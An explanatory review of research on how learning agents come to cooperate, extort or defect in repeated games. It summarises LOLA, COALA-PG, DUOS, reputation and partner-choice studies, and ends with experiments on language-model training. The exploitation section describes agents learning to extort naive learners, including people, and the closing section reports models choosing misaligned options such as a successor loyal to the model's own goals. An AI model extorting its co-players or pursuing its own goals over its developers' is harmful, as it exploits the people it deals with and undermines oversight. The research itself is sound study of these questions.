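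Pairs of LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation. Foerster and colleagues also report that LOLA agents' play matched tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. The rewards are better evidence of cooperation than these percentages. The 20.8% can't mean that a fifth of the naive pairs cooperated, because their average reward would then have been about −1.8, higher than it was.

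These agents computed their gradients exactly, which is possible only in very simple games. When LOLA agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, their average payoff was −1.17. In the Coin Game, two agents of different colors move around a grid. An agent gets a point for picking up any coin but loses two points whenever the other takes a coin of its color. Naive learners took coins regardless of color, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own.

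### Doing without the co-player's parameters

The LOLA update needs the co-player's parameters, θ₂, which an agent working for someone else would be unlikely to disclose. Foerster and colleagues had each agent fit a model of the co-player to its observed moves and use the model's parameters instead. In the Coin Game, agents still favored coins of their own color, but these made up about 60% of the coins they picked up, down from about 80% when they used the true parameters. Picking up coins indiscriminately would give about 50%.

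LOLA also assumes that the other agent will take a naive learning step, which is false whenever both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behavior as "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape its co-player without adjusting to being shaped itself. LOLA agents can move away from stable outcomes where naive learners would stay.

Later methods avoid both problems by not modelling the co-player's update. M-FOS, which Lu and colleagues published in 2022, treats the co-player's whole course of learning as one long game. The agent plays many matches in a row against a co-player that learns between them, and trains on the total reward. If being lenient in the third match makes the co-player more cooperative in the tenth, the agent can discover this by trial and error, without a formula for the co-player's learning. The original M-FOS still took both players' policies as input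 in simple games.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement with a method called COALA-PG. The agent is a neural network whose input is the history of play across many matches, which contains traces of the co-player's learning. Real learners update on a batch of games at once, so a move in one game affects how the co-player later plays in all of them. COALA-PG therefore credits each move with the later reward averaged over the whole batch. Earlier methods gave that influence the wrong weight and learned poorly as a result.

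Advantage Alignment, the rule that Piche and colleagues apply to language models, requires an estimate of how good each action is for the co-player but no second derivatives.

### Extortion

All of these methods raise the shaper's own reward, and against a naive learner the most profitable course is not fair cooperation. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that one player in a long prisoner's dilemma can force a linear relation between the two players' scores. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts the result. An extortionate strategy enforces

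own score − P = χ × (co-player's score − P),

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. Whatever the two players gain over mutual defection, they split χ to 1. With χ equal to 1 the strategy is tit-for-tat, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* points out, so extortion is a lopsided form of reciprocity.

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and χ = 3, one such strategy works as follows.

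| Last round | Extorter's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

A co-player that always defects gets 1 per round, and so does the extorter. If the co-player always cooperates, it gets 1.91 and the extorter gets 3.73, more than the 3 the extorter would get from mutual cooperation. The co-player can raise its own score only by raising the extorter's score three times as much, and its best reply is to always cooperate. A naive learner will follow its gradient to that strategy.

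If two players both use this strategy and stick to it, each one's gain must be three times the other's. That is possible only if both gains are zero, so each player gets 1, no more than two defectors would get.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

If the two extorters are still learning, however, each gets more reward by cooperating more with the other. Meulemans and colleagues based their explanation of cooperation on this, and tested it using policies made up of five numbers, exact gradients and 32 random seeds.

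In the first experiment, a learning-aware agent trained with naive learners. Such an agent trains on the reward from a whole course of its co-player's learning. It learned to extort the naive learners, even when it started out always defecting. Two agents that had learned extortion this way then trained against each other, and both became cooperative. In the last experiment, whole groups trained from scratch. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection.

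The naive learners are necessary because they change quickly. A learning-aware agent updates only after a long series of matches. A naive co-player updates many times during that series, so the agent's rewards reflect how it influenced the co-player's learning. Another learning-aware agent does not update during the series. Without naive learners in the group, the agents therefore get no evidence that defecting now makes a co-player less cooperative later, and they have no reason to move away from mutual defection. Playing against naive learners leads learning-aware agents from defection to extortion, and playing against one another then leads them to cooperation.

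This also explains why LOLA works and when it stops working. A LOLA agent imagines a naive learner that starts from the co-player's actual policy. If the agent looks only a step or so ahead, the imagined learner still resembles the real co-player, so the update contains both pressures. After many steps, the imagined learner has moved far from the real one and only the incentive to extort remains. In Meulemans and colleagues' simulations, LOLA agents with a short look-ahead cooperated and agents with a long one got low rewards. The researchers then froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and found that it extorted a new naive learner, so the low rewards came from both agents trying to extort each other rather than from plain defection. The outcome improved when they added back a term for the co-player's actual policy. The simulations are a good test of the explanation because it predicted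 both the low rewards and this improvement.

The same pattern appeared across five seeds when neural networks learned from sampled games. In a mixed group, COALA-PG agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with one another, although they weren't told which kind of co-player they faced. With the same network and mix of partners, the whole group learned to defect under the M-FOS rule. A mixed population is evidently not enough for cooperation if the learning rule handles an agent's influence on its co-players badly.

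### Training against varied partners

Weis and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Meulemans's, asked whether agents need a special learning rule. They proposed that the same agent can be both a naive learner and an extorter. A neural network with a memory can adapt to its co-player within a single game without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. An agent that adapts this way behaves like a naive learner, so others can extort it. Training changes its weights between games, and those slower changes can teach it to extort others.

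In their set-up, each game lasts 100 rounds. Players score 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When one exploits the other, the exploiter scores 2 and the other player scores −1. Each agent plays half its training games against another learner and half against random fixed policies. It isn't told which kind of co-player it faces, so it has to infer this from the moves.

Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The other was their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A PPI agent has a model that predicts the next moves, including its own, as well as the next observation and reward. Before acting, the agent uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds, then shifts its choice slightly towards the action with the better predicted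 return. The researchers first trained the model on 200,000 games between random fixed policies, then retrained it 30 times, each time on all the games collected so far.

With both algorithms, agents in the mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other. The two ablations mentioned earlier, each run with ten seeds, ended in mutual defection. In one, agents trained without the fixed policies. In the other, agents received their co-player's identity at the start of each game, given as the fixed policy's five probabilities or as a blank code if the co-player was another learner.

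In the more informative ablation, agents with identified partners met exactly the same random policies but still defected against other learners. This suggests that the mixed pool does not work simply because some random policies reward cooperation and agents carry the habit over to each other. An agent that knows it faces a learner can keep a separate way of playing against learners, and this part of its policy never gets practice in adapting to strangers.

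In the PPI ablation without a mixed pool, the researchers also changed the model's initial training data from games between fixed policies to random sequences of moves, so either change could have caused the defection. The A2C agents had no initial training of this kind, so this problem doesn't affect their result.

Weis and colleagues then tested the mechanism one step at a time.

1. They trained a PPI agent against random fixed policies only. It learned to identify a new co-player and switch to the best reply within the game.
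2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it and took the larger share of the reward.
3. They took two of these extorters and trained them against each other. Each made the other more cooperative within a game, and training then reinforced the change from game to game.

The results for A2C were less clear. The new agent in step 2 earned about 1.25 per round, compared with about 0.9 for its PPI counterpart, but its play was irregular and looked more like a trick against one particular opponent than like extortion. The relapses into defection described earlier came in step 3, which had five seeds for A2C. The mechanism is therefore much better supported for PPI than for A2C, although the result would be easy to reuse if it held for A2C, which is the standard algorithm.

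### What the experiment settles and what it leaves open

These results show that self-interested learners can reach cooperation without a rule that models the co-player's learning, and that in this game the choice of training partners determines whether they do. Ten seeds may be too few to support further conclusions, but the difference between the pool and the ablations is large.

The stepwise test shows that each link in the chain can occur by itself, but not that the chain is why agents in the mixed pool cooperate. Testing that would require blocking a link, for example by preventing extortion while leaving the pool as it is, and seeing whether cooperation disappears. Some evidence from partway through training supports the explanation. Agents in the mixed pool opened their games by trying to extort each other, then cooperated more as the game went on. Against fixed policies that did not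 resemble tit-for-tat, they mostly defected.

The experiment also tested only one diverse pool, with one way of drawing policies and one share of games, so it doesn't show whether a tenth of the games would have been enough or whether a narrower range of partners would do. In a game with two moves and one round of memory, five random numbers can produce any possible partner. No similar method exists for a negotiation in ordinary language, where a policy drawn at random would produce gibberish. The designer would have to choose the partners, and the result might depend on the choice.

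Reciprocity is also unusually easy in a two-player game, because an agent that stops cooperating punishes only the co-player that defected. In a larger group, the same response also hurts those who cooperated. Cooperation here is a single move that the other player sees immediately. Meulemans and colleagues also tested a game where cooperation is less simple, in which two agents collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. COALA-PG agents trained in a mixed group cleaned more, attacked each other less and earned more than agents trained with rival methods. That game still had only two players, and Weis and colleagues have not tried their simpler method in it.

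### A learning rule found by search

People designed all the learning rules described so far. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a computer to search for one and called the result DUOS.

A DUOS agent starts with a random policy and plays a series of 20-round matches against the same co-player. Its learning rule is a separate neural network. After each match, this network receives a summary of how often each situation came up, how often the co-player cooperated in it, and what the agent earned. It then outputs a change to the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. The researchers trained the network over many such series to maximise the agent's reward over a whole series, and then froze it. In use, the network has no access to the co-player's policy, rewards or learning method.

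In the main phase of training, the agent's partners were copies of itself (40% of the weight), naive learners (40%), policies that almost always cooperated (10%), and policies that almost always defected (10%). In games against copies, Lee and colleagues credited each agent with the average of both players' rewards. This turns self-play into a team game, so DUOS's cooperation with copies was partly rewarded and is not fully emergent. In describing a later variant, the researchers reply that because the game is symmetric and both copies run the same rule, improving the average is the same as improving one copy's expected reward. This is correct when one person chooses a single rule for both players, but not when two owners train their agents separately, which is the situation that makes cooperation hard.

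The table shows average rewards per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. SHAPER is related to M-FOS and relies on its own history of play. POLA, from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), is a revision of LOLA. LOLA and POLA used a fitted model of the co-player.

| Co-player | DUOS earned | Co-player earned |
|---|---|---|
| Another DUOS agent | 2.93 | 2.93 |
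| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| POLA | 1.28 | 1.48 |

DUOS averaged 2.18 against its eight rivals, the highest score of the nine entrants, with LOLA second at 1.96. DUOS earned less than its opponent in six of the eight pairings but had the highest total reward, much as tit-for-tat did in Axelrod's tournaments. Part of its lead came from exploiting the naive learner. Without that pairing, DUOS would still be first, but by 1.93 to 1.83. Both scores are well below the 3 that agents earn from mutual cooperation. DUOS cooperates almost perfectly with other DUOS agents but only inconsistently with other shapers.

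The results were stable across all five training seeds. Agents from different seeds cooperated about as well as agents from the same seed, so DUOS does not need an exact copy of itself as a partner to cooperate. DUOS outscored the naive learner on every seed.

Results in other games were more mixed. DUOS came second in matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and fifth of seven in a stag hunt that its rule had not been trained on. The researchers trained a separate version for the Coin Game with three seeds, but the search only produced ordinary reinforcement learning. They suspect that they restricted the form of the rule too much. So far, search has discovered shaping only in games with two moves.

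Lee and colleagues also tested whether an opponent could learn to exploit DUOS. Six times, they trained a new exploiter that could see DUOS's current policy before every match, added it to the pool of partners, and continued training the rule. They then trained new exploiters and compared their rewards with those of a simple reference strategy. In matching pennies, the exploiters' advantage fell from 0.376 to 0.144 per round, and it fell in all ten runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the reference strategy was tit-for-tat, DUOS was already fairly hard to exploit, and the extra training did not clearly help. The exploiters' advantage went from 0.106 to 0.078, but it fell in only three of five runs, and the confidence interval for the change included zero.

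Before the tournament, the researchers tried to reproduce each rival method's published results, and several attempts failed. None of six runs of Advantage Alignment reproduced its result in the prisoner's dilemma, though the researchers had to rebuild that experiment because its code had not been released. They also had to rebuild COALA-PG. Their version learned to shape naive learners as described, but in a mixed group it scored 0.035 on a measure for which they had set a pass mark of 0.5. These failures may be due to errors in the reconstructions. Still, the finding that mixed groups cooperate is central to the explanation, and the positive evidence for it comes from two papers by overlapping teams. Lee and colleagues did not test the set-up that Weis and colleagues used, and an independent repeat of it would be more informative than another variation by the same team.

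### Shaping as a means of exploitation

One objection to this work is that a method for steering what others learn will serve exploitation as readily as cooperation. This is true of the LOLA update, which uses the co-player's interests only to predict what the co-player will learn.

By the end of matches between DUOS and a naive learner, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. The naive learner averaged a payoff of 0.90 per round, less than the 1 it would have received from permanent mutual defection, so it did worse than a victim of extortion in Press and Dyson's sense. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS's final policy held fixed from the start, the naive learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, so DUOS got its results by changing its policy as the naive learner learned. This pairing is a success if judged by joint payoff,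 which was 4.86 per round compared with 2 for mutual defection.

Computer programs can also extort people. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, volunteers played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and the volunteers knew they were facing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and the volunteers ended up cooperating with both at similar rates. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

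Shaping can benefit the agent being shaped. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, a naive learner scored −1.54 per round against a LOLA agent and −1.99 against another naive learner. The LOLA agent scored higher, at −1.28, but both did better than two naive learners playing each other. In the river game, naive learners paired with COALA-PG agents earned about 40% more than those paired with agents trained by rival shaping methods, because there were more apples to collect.

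The stronger reply to the objection is that extortion stops benefiting an agent once its co-player can extort too, and the two would-be extorters then push each other into cooperation. That happened during training, while both agents could still change, and it need not happen between agents that have finished training. M-FOS and SHAPER both trained only against naive learners, and when they met in Lee and colleagues' tournament they earned 1.42 and 1.35 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, not much better than mutual defection. They did worse in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to swerve or go straight. Each driver scores 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. M-FOS averaged 0.06 and SHAPER 0.26 because both had learned to go straight.

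Giving way also has a drawback, because an agent that avoids crashes by yielding gives others a reason to build agents that don't. A DUOS rule trained on Chicken itself yielded to such opponents and earned more than the rule carried over from the prisoner's dilemma, 2.11 per round compared with 1.81. But M-FOS's score rose from 1.60 to 2.31 when the yielding rule took part, and a trained exploiter's advantage over that rule was 0.885, compared with 0.020 over the rule that stood firm.

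Naive learners thus make cooperation possible in these simulations, but they are also exploited. This does no harm in a training pool, where they are programs the designer can discard. But if the agents will be deployed in a mixed population, the naive learners may be people or other people's simpler agents. To get cooperation without exploitation, a designer would have to train the agent with both kinds of partner, then test it against naive learners and measure their rewards as well as the total.

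## Simulations that change rewards, reputation or information

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing one of two moves, but in most real dilemmas it has to learn a course of behavior, and many steps may pass before anyone benefits. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, called such games sequential social dilemmas. They sort a game's policies into cooperative and defecting ones by some measure of behavior, play the policies against each other, and enter the long-run rewards in a two-by-two table. The game qualifies if the table has the payoffs of a social dilemma.

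In one game, Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Removing the other agent earns no reward, but it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of values. They learned to fire more often when apples were scarce and when removal lasted longer. In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and both get a reward if they are close by when one catches it.

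Gathering and Wolfpack both produce the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) compared agents with small neural networks to agents with larger ones, which can carry out more complex strategies. Agents with larger networks attacked each other more in Gathering, however scarce the apples were, but hunted together more in Wolfpack. This is probably because hunting together takes close coordination, whereas in Gathering attacking takes skill and an agent can cooperate by ignoring its rival. An intervention that increases cooperation in the two-move game could therefore reduce it in a richer game with the same payoff table.

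### Did cooperation emerge, or did the designer install it?

Changing agents' rewards may change the game they are playing. Greed and fear measure how much. Greed is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating (T − R), and fear is what it loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting (P − S). With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, greed is 2 and fear is 1. If an added reward pushes both below zero, cooperating is the better move whatever the other player does, and no dilemma remains.

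The most direct way to test the effect of an added reward, reputation system or source of information is to remove it. Researchers can do this after training to see whether cooperation continues in the original game, or before training to see whether cooperation appears at all.

### Rewards that depend on what others earn

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) penalises agents for unequal results. One penalty, similar to guilt, applies when an agent is ahead of the others, and another, similar to envy, applies when it is behind.

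Suppose guilt reduces a player's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by 60% of its lead. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2, less than the 3 for mutual cooperation, so greed falls from 2 to −1. Fear stays at 1, because a player that cooperates with a defector is behind and feels no guilt. The result is a stag hunt, where cooperating is the better choice only if the other player cooperates with probability above 1/2. Envy at the same rate makes cooperation harder, because it lowers the payoff for cooperating with a defector from 0 to −3, which raises fear to 4.

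The experiments fit the first half of this calculation, because guilt worked only if enough agents in the group had it. It did best in public-goods games such as Cleanup, a larger version of the river-cleaning game that Meulemans and colleagues used. In groups of five guilt-prone agents, two took on the cleaning and the group's total reward was high. Envy did better in commons games, where picking too many apples stops them growing back, and a few envious agents were enough. The two-move game doesn't show this benefit of envy, probably because its players can't punish someone who takes too much.

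Guilt stopped helping when the researchers delayed the penalty. It evidently works partly because it arrives at once, whereas the damage from neglecting the river shows up much later. By the test above, the researchers installed the motive to cooperate, although they didn't tell the agents how many of them should clean.

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gave agents preferences about each other's rewards during training and then removed them. In each training game, a random draw set how much each agent's reward depended on the other's. The agents saw only a noisy version of the draw, and the amount of noise differed from agent to agent.

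The payoffs were 4, 2, 0 and −2. If an agent gives its co-player's payoff a weight of w and its own a weight of 1 − w, exploiting a cooperator is worth 4(1 − w) − 2w = 4 − 6w, and cooperating is worth 2. In a single round, cooperating is better when w exceeds 1/3, and the same threshold applies against a defector. An agent that knows the weights has little need to watch its co-player's moves, but one that doesn't has to infer from them whether it has met a friend. Baker hypothesized that this would teach agents to reciprocate.

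For the test, Baker removed the shared rewards and the noise, so agents played the ordinary game. Over ten runs, agents trained selfishly always defected. Agents trained with random preferences cooperated with copies of themselves, and defected more against a co-player that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

The ablations suggest that altruism alone did not produce this reciprocity. When both agents received the same noisy information, they ended in mutual defection. When they were equally uncertain but received different readings, they cooperated, but often went on cooperating with a co-player that always defected. Reciprocity never appeared among agents that shared rewards equally and knew it. This resembles what happened when Weis and colleagues hid co-players' identities, because in both cases agents had to judge a co-player by its behavior. But the explanation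 doesn't carry over to Baker's experiments in Cleanup and a commons game called Harvest, where random sharing raised the total reward whether or not agents were uncertain.

Another of Baker's games shows that a high level of cooperation isn't always desirable. Three agents competed for food that could keep only two of them alive. Agents trained with random preferences died less often than selfish ones. But with enough uncertainty in training, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game, because the other two had formed a team and kept it away from the food.

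### Payments and fines from outside

Instead of changing what agents care about, a designer can add an outside party that pays and fines them. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, trained such a planner to maximise the players' total reward from the original game. Its payments affect that total only by changing what the players learn, so the planner has to look ahead to their next learning step. It adjusts its own parameters, θₚ, in proportion to

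Σᵢ ηᵢ (∂²Vᵢᵖ/∂θₚ∂θᵢ)(∂V/∂θᵢ).

Here ηᵢ is player i's step size, Vᵢᵖ is the reward the player expects from the planner, and V is the group's total reward. The first bracket measures how changing the payments alters the player's next step, and the second measures how much that step raises V. The rule's look-ahead is based on LOLA's, but its purpose is to raise the group's total reward.

Each player had no memory and a single parameter, which set its chance of cooperating. The players failed to reach mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or the stag hunt on their own, but learned to cooperate with the planner's help. The planner began by rewarding cooperation, which required only a small total in rewards while few players cooperated. Once most of them did, penalizing defection required a smaller total, and the planner switched to that. The amounts it handed out then fell towards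 zero, because hardly anyone defected.

A fine can deter players even if nobody ever pays it, so cooperation may still have depended on the planner when its payments fell. Greed and fear had both dropped below zero in the modified game, which means the planner had installed cooperation by making it earn more whatever the partner did. When Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off partway through, cooperation lasted in some games and needed continued intervention in others. It could last in their stag hunt because a player whose partner cooperates gets 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, and so has no reason to change. In their prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns 1 more, and players without memory cannot punish it.

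### Reputation as a reward and as information

Reputation can do the planner's work without a central authority. In Ren, Yao and colleagues' *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 400 agents sit on a grid and play with their four neighbours. After each round they rate one another, and each agent's ratings feed into a reputation, ρ, between 0 and 1. The agent then learns from its payoff multiplied by

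β + (1 − β)ρ,

where β sets how much of the payoff is safe from reputation.

Mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 1, and mutual defection gives 0. Suppose β is 0.5, exploiting a cooperator gives 1.3, and reputation is 0.9 for cooperators and 0.1 for defectors. Adjusted for reputation, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 0.95, while exploiting one is worth 0.55 × 1.3, or about 0.72. This removes the incentive to exploit cooperators (greed) but not the incentive to avoid being exploited (fear), because cooperating with a defector still brings a loss. An agent therefore does well by cooperating only if enough of its neighbours cooperate too. In the simulations, cooperators survived in clusters, which spread once agents had learned to give defectors bad ratings.

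An ablation let agents see reputations without changing their rewards. The table shows how much the agents cooperated after training. Ren and colleagues ran each experiment five times.

| Game (payoff for exploiting, payoff for being exploited) | No reputation | Reputation as information only | Reputation also in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild prisoner's dilemma (1.1, −0.1) | 0% | 95% | 100% |
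| Harsher prisoner's dilemma (1.3, −0.3) | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Mild stag hunt (0.9, −0.1) | 10% | 98% | 100% |
| Harsher stag hunt (0.7, −0.3) | 28% | 99% | 100% |

In the mild prisoner's dilemma, information alone produced cooperation, and altering the reward added little. In the harsher one, all of the cooperation came from the altered reward. Testing only the full method would have made reputation seem responsible for both results.

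The ratings were partly learned. Agents rated neighbours by how much they gained from them, with a penalty for disagreeing with other raters. A small penalty raised cooperation, but when agreement counted as much as the agents' own gains and the temptation to defect was high, cooperation was lower than with any other setting.

### Choosing partners

An agent that can leave a bad partner can punish defection without any change to its rewards. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) tested this in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using pairs of agents that learned both whether to cooperate and whether to stay connected. Each agent got a reward of 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected or they were disconnected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. Each condition had 15 seeds.

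When both agents learned from scratch, they never learned to cooperate, even if they could disconnect in every round. They also failed to cooperate when one agent followed a fixed rule of ostracism, staying with a partner that had just cooperated and leaving one that had just defected. Both agents soon learned to defect, so the ostracising agent had no cooperation to reward.

Cooperation did appear when one of the two agents was fixed to always cooperate and could disconnect in every round. At first its partner learned to exploit it. The cooperator then learned to try to connect more often after its partner had cooperated (63% of the time) than after its partner had defected (40%), and mutual cooperation recovered. When the agents could disconnect only in every second round, cooperation collapsed. When the fixed agent played tit-for-tat instead, most pairs cooperated even without the option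 to leave.

The designer had therefore built cooperation into one agent, while the other learned to cooperate for its own reward. A designer may not need to build cooperation into any agent if agents have good alternatives to a bad partner. In Son, Hailes and Musolesi's *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), 32 agents learned from scratch and could choose any of the others as a partner, and mutual cooperation became common. An agent that avoided a defector could play with someone else, whereas Ueshima and colleagues' agents earned nothing while disconnected. The payoffs in Son and colleagues' game also made cooperation easier to sustain. By the grim-trigger formula, cooperation can be stable there at any discount factor above 0.2, compared with 0.5 in Ueshima and colleagues' game.

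Son and colleagues also ran simulations in which agents met random neighbours in a fixed network instead of choosing their partners. They generated 100 networks of each of three types. The more neighbours agents had, the more they defected. When each possible link had more than a 20% chance of existing, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. The researchers reason that an agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same strategy several times in a row, which has much the same effect as a lower discount factor. In one type of network, defection rose as the paths between agents became shorter, even though the number of links stayed the same. This may be because defection could spread in fewer steps. Restricting whom agents meet may therefore raise cooperation without changing the rewards.

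### Knowing who the co-player is and what it has done

The agents that chose their partners saw each candidate's most recent moves, which the candidate could have made against any agent. In half of the settings, they also saw a number identifying the candidate. When agents saw only one past move, adding the number cut mutual cooperation to less than 30% of interactions. When they saw five or ten past moves, mutual cooperation stayed above 50%, and there was no clear difference across 20 seeds per setting between agents that saw the numbers and agents that didn't.

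Son and colleagues attribute the harm to a difference in how much defectors and cooperators have to learn. Other agents rarely choose a defector, so it mostly plays with the partner it has picked and needs to learn how to exploit only that one. Several agents may choose the same cooperator, and if it treats each of them as a separate case, it has to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. Without the numbers, whatever it learned from one exploiter would apply to all of them. With longer histories, agents rely less on the numbers and more on behavior, so what they learn from one partner again applies to others. This explanation fits the finding that partner choices were most concentrated on a few agents when histories were short and identities were known, though the researchers didn't directly vary how much agents had to learn.

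Longer histories also had a drawback, because defectors could use them to seek out unconditional cooperators and avoid retaliators. A defector cannot tell from one cooperative move whether an agent cooperates with everyone or retaliates against defectors, but it often can from ten moves, because a retaliator's record contains some defections. Without identity numbers, mutual cooperation reached a similar level for all three history lengths, but it peaked after around 100,000 rounds with the longer histories and about 50,000 with the shortest.

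Identity can also help. In one of Baker's experiments, three agents took turns playing the prisoner's dilemma while all of them watched. Baker kept one agent out until the last round, then matched it with a co-player it had only observed. Agents that had trained with random, uncertain preferences usually defected against a co-player that had defected against others, and cooperated with one that had cooperated. They could not have done this without telling the others apart. But Baker gave every agent a new random identity in each game, so an identity was useful only for linking an agent to its past behavior. Son and colleagues' agents kept the same identity numbers throughout training, so they could learn a fixed response to each number. This difference may explain why identity helped in one case and hurt in the other. An experiment could test this by comparing lasting and temporary identities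 in the same game.

### Whether installed preferences last

A designer who wants cooperative agents may not mind that their concern for others was built in. That concern is still valuable if it lasts despite co-players that try to exploit it and owners who could switch to a more profitable agent.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, tested resistance to exploitation most directly. Their agent learns from its own reward only, and also learns to predict how its co-player will respond to each move. To value a move, it adds two estimates:

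own value of the move + α × the value it would expect in the co-player's place.

For the second estimate, the agent swaps the two roles in its own value function, so it never needs to see the co-player's reward. With this experiment's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, exploiting a cooperator is worth 4 + 0α and cooperating is worth 3 + 3α. Counting only the current round, cooperating is better if α exceeds 1/3. But the same threshold applies against a defector, so an agent with a higher α should cooperate even while its co-player exploits it.

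Two copies of the agent reached full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and a third game, and sustained it across five random seeds. The designer left the reward unchanged but added concern for the co-player to the agent's value estimates, so this cooperation was also built in. Against an ordinary self-interested learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent earned 0.7 per round while the learner earned 3.7.

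Morri and colleagues then gave the agent a second, hostile policy, which subtracts the co-player's estimated value instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how far the co-player's moves fall short of what a cooperator would have done for it. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a set number of steps and then returns to cooperating. The self-interested learner came to cooperate with this agent, and together they earned 5.99 per round out of a possible 6. Two self-interested learners playing each other earned 2. The learner's cooperation was emergent because its own reward and algorithm had not changed. It was also free to learn throughout, so it had the chance to find a way to exploit the agent. Baker's check was weaker in this respect because it used a fixed co-player that always defected, rather than one trained to exploit the agents.

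Punishment worked less well where defection was harder to recognise. In the two-player river game, two self-interested learners earned a total reward of 14. The total was 18 when the always-cooperative agent replaced one of them, and 16 when the punishing agent did. The results varied too much between runs to rank the three pairings with confidence. The punishing agent tried to knock its co-player out of the game about 60,000 times during training, compared with 31,000 for the always-cooperative agent.

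Selection by owners has been tested much less. Morri and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues (2019) that used an evolutionary process to find added rewards that encourage altruism, but agents did not compete to be kept in their own experiments. Their figures still allow a rough comparison. In the prisoner's dilemma, a total of 6 is possible only if both players get 3. An owner whose rival uses a self-interested learner would therefore earn about 3 per round with the punishing agent, 1 with another self-interested learner and 0.7 with the always-cooperative agent. Based on earnings alone, the owner would keep the punishing agent and discard the always-cooperative one. If the rival already uses the punishing agent, however, the owner earns about 3 with either a punishing agent or a self-interested learner, and so has no financial reason to prefer the agent with the installed preference.

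## Experiments on how language models are trained

The agents in the simulations started from random policies or from values that a designer had set. A language model has probably been trained on discussions of the prisoner's dilemma before it plays the game, and its developers have also trained it to be a helpful assistant. Any attempt to shape how it treats other agents builds on that earlier training or has to overcome it.

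### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage could affect cooperation.

- Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The result is a base model. Its documents describe both fair dealing and betrayal, and the mix may influence how the model behaves as an agent. Many developers end with a shorter phase on selected data, known as midtraining.
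- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example conversations. These mostly show an assistant helping a user, so they probably contain little about repeated dealings with a rival.
- Preference training compares pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. It can favor a choice that looks kind without testing where that choice leads over many rounds.
- Reinforcement learning rewards the model for results. If the results are points in a game, the model faces the same incentives as the learners in the simulations.

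### Adding documents to pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on pretraining, the first stage of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the material about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more got ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

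The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The misalignment score is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the misaligned option.

| Training data | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
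|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

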